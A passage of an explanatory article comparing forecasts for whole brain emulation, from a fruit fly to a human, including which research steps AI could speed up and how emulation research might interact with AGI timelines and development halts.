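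Only 12.1 percent of the memory researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract many people with a special interest in uploading. But expertise in synapses doesn't make someone good at predicting how a scanning industry will grow. The question also didn't specify how capable AI would become, so respondents may have made very different assumptions.

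### Schons's estimate

Schons is much more optimistic. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years of 2026, given about $100 million. He bases this on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. If that emulation succeeds, he suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates and budgets optimistic. He says the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

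The table puts the forecasts together. For the survey, the years in brackets are the median 10 and 90 percent dates.

| Forecast | Method | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | random scenarios | not given | not given | 2064 (median, if it ever happens) |
| Eth and colleagues | judgement among scenarios | not given | not given | probably by 2063 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | survey | worm, 2045 (2035–2055) | 2065 (2045–2095) | 2125 (2075–2200) |
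| Schons | trends and expert conversations | fly or fish, 2029–2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Schons expects an emulated fly or fish more than ten years before the typical neuroscientist expects an emulated worm. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of emulation. The survey defined it as a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it came from, while Schons means a generic brain, without any one person's memories or personality. His date for a human brain, the late 2040s, also assumes that things go well, whereas the neuroscientists put the chance at 50 percent by 2125. They put it at 10 percent by 2075, which falls within his wider range.

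His forecast also requires proofreading to become almost automatic and modellers to learn to infer neurons' activity from their structure and molecules, a step he calls speculative. Mapping must also get cheaper to fit his budget for a human brain, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

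Schons expects AI to provide "extraordinary acceleration in some places", but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Suppose a project takes 12 years of computer work and 8 years of laboratory work, one after the other. If AI makes the computer work 100 times faster, those 12 years shrink to about six weeks, but the project still takes just over 8 years.

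The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed estimate of what would be left if superintelligent AI, far better than people at research, had removed every obstacle that isn't physical.

| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the wiring | tracing, proofreading | weeks of chemical treatment, then imaging with a limited number of microscopes |
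| Finding how neurons respond and learn | choosing experiments, analysing results, simulating molecules | growing neurons in a dish, at one to three months per batch |
| Testing the model | finding mistakes and suggesting corrections | scanning more mice and observing living ones |

The middle task takes the longest in the memo's schedule, at 3 to 12 months. Researchers would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, wait, and preserve them to measure how their molecules had changed. Each measurement destroys the cell, so researchers can measure each cell at only one moment. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, because nobody has tried to find the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

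Testing on at least one mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Done one after another, the three tasks take between 7 and 20 months. The memo's author puts the total at about 6 months if nearly everything goes right, and thinks more than 12 is more realistic. (The summary at the top says "several years", which is longer than the schedule itself supports.)

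The author estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, so scanning it in three months, as the schedule requires, would take about 64,000. Factories would have to build these while biologists were still working out which molecules to look for. No one has yet demonstrated the design, which combines the detail of one existing method with the speed of another.

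The estimate is for a year or more after superintelligence, with about $10 billion to spend and robots or workers ready to do the work, so "a year after AGI" is misleading. If AI took several years to get from human level to superintelligence, emulation could arrive several years after human-level AI.

### Could AI do biology faster?

Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. If AI sped up this work tenfold too, Schons's two decades or so would become about two years, and the century in the neuroscientists' forecast would become about ten. Even on this optimistic view, emulation would come years after powerful AI. Amodei also accepted that cells and animals limit how fast experiments can go.

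To shorten the gap to weeks, AI would have to avoid the slow physical steps. It might simulate the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. The memo's author estimates that each simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million with current methods, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. But a simulation records every moment rather than just one, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulated measurements than real ones. AI could also invent algorithms that make simulations much cheaper, while cells would still take as long to grow. Researchers would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulations.

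AI might also find a better way to scan. The memo's author doubts this, partly because getting petabytes out of a living brain would require an "extraordinary data rate". But the author estimates the brain's wiring at two petabytes, and scanning that over a year would take only about 63 megabytes per second, which an ordinary hard disk can manage. The harder problem is reaching every synapse without damaging the tissue. Light and MRI can't do it, and the author admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

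Testing may be the hardest step to shorten. A small mistake in a learning rule might not affect behaviour until the model has been running for weeks. AI could run the model faster than real time, but researchers would still have to wait for a living mouse to learn, sleep and forget.

### Could emulation research bring AI sooner?

Emulation research could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post about the risks of AI, argues that a complete emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be "quite bad". Reproducing some of the brain's useful abilities is much easier than copying the whole brain. If researchers discovered the rule by which a mouse's synapses learn, for example, AI companies could try it in an artificial network within days, long before anyone had scanned a human brain.

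The effect depends on what the researchers study. A LessWrong commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed with it but thought mapping whole brains could be an exception. A wiring map doesn't show how synapses change, so it gives AI developers much less to copy than a learning rule would.

The memo's author estimates that the effect would be tiny. The calculation starts from a guess that neuroscience contributes 3 percent of AI progress. The author found only two major ideas in deep learning that owed a strong debt to brain science, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, and nothing comparable in recent years. An investment of $100 million in emulation would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

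0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

so the investment would bring AI forward by less than a day. The author's range is 0.2 to 4 days.

This is a reasonable answer for a small, ordinary research programme, but it has three weaknesses. It treats a dollar spent on emulation as no more useful to AI than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience, although emulation requires the learning rules that AI developers might want. It relies on the small contribution neuroscience has made to AI so far, but nobody had those rules, so the past doesn't show how useful they would be. And it considers only $100 million of spending. A human emulation programme that spent $20 billion over ten years would at least double the $1–2 billion a year that the author thinks the relevant neuroscience receives.

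An average also hides the possibility of a breakthrough. The author considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AI forward by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, but the likely outcomes are no gain or a gain of five years. The author calls these numbers generous, and they could be, since AI developers can test new learning rules without waiting for biologists and their existing methods keep improving.

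### What would change the order?

The memo's author goes slightly too far in seeing "essentially no overlap" between the dates for emulation and for AGI. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' even-odds date for AGI is 2047, which is close to Schons's date for a human emulation. But Schons's date is optimistic and the researchers' date is a median, so AGI is still much more likely to come first.

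A long halt in AI development could allow brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI, but the halt would have to begin before human-level AI and last about 20 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule. The memo assumes that a halt has a constant risk of collapse, so the chance that it lasts T years is e^(−T/L), where L is its average length in years. If L is 10, the chance that it lasts 20 years is about 14 percent.

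If a halt began after AI had become good enough to do most of the research, emulation might need only a year or two, and the halt would have an 82 percent chance of lasting two years. Human-level AI would already have arrived, but emulations might still come before AI progressed much further. The rules would have to let researchers use powerful AI for emulation while banning work on stronger systems. The author gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10 percent chance that countries could agree on a halt, or 1 percent for both.

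Far more money would help too. The memo's author puts annual spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars. The author thinks hundreds of billions, the amount now going into AI, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI. A sudden $1 billion would help less than one might expect, because it takes years to train people and build laboratories, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If AGI is less than five years away, the author expects almost no benefit.

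AI could also stall because developers lack an idea that only brain research can supply, but even then, emulation of a human brain might not come first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes emulation from "neuromorphic" AGI, which is based loosely on the principles of the human brain. If emulation researchers found the missing idea in a fly or mouse brain, engineers could use it to build human-level AI without waiting for a scan of a human brain.
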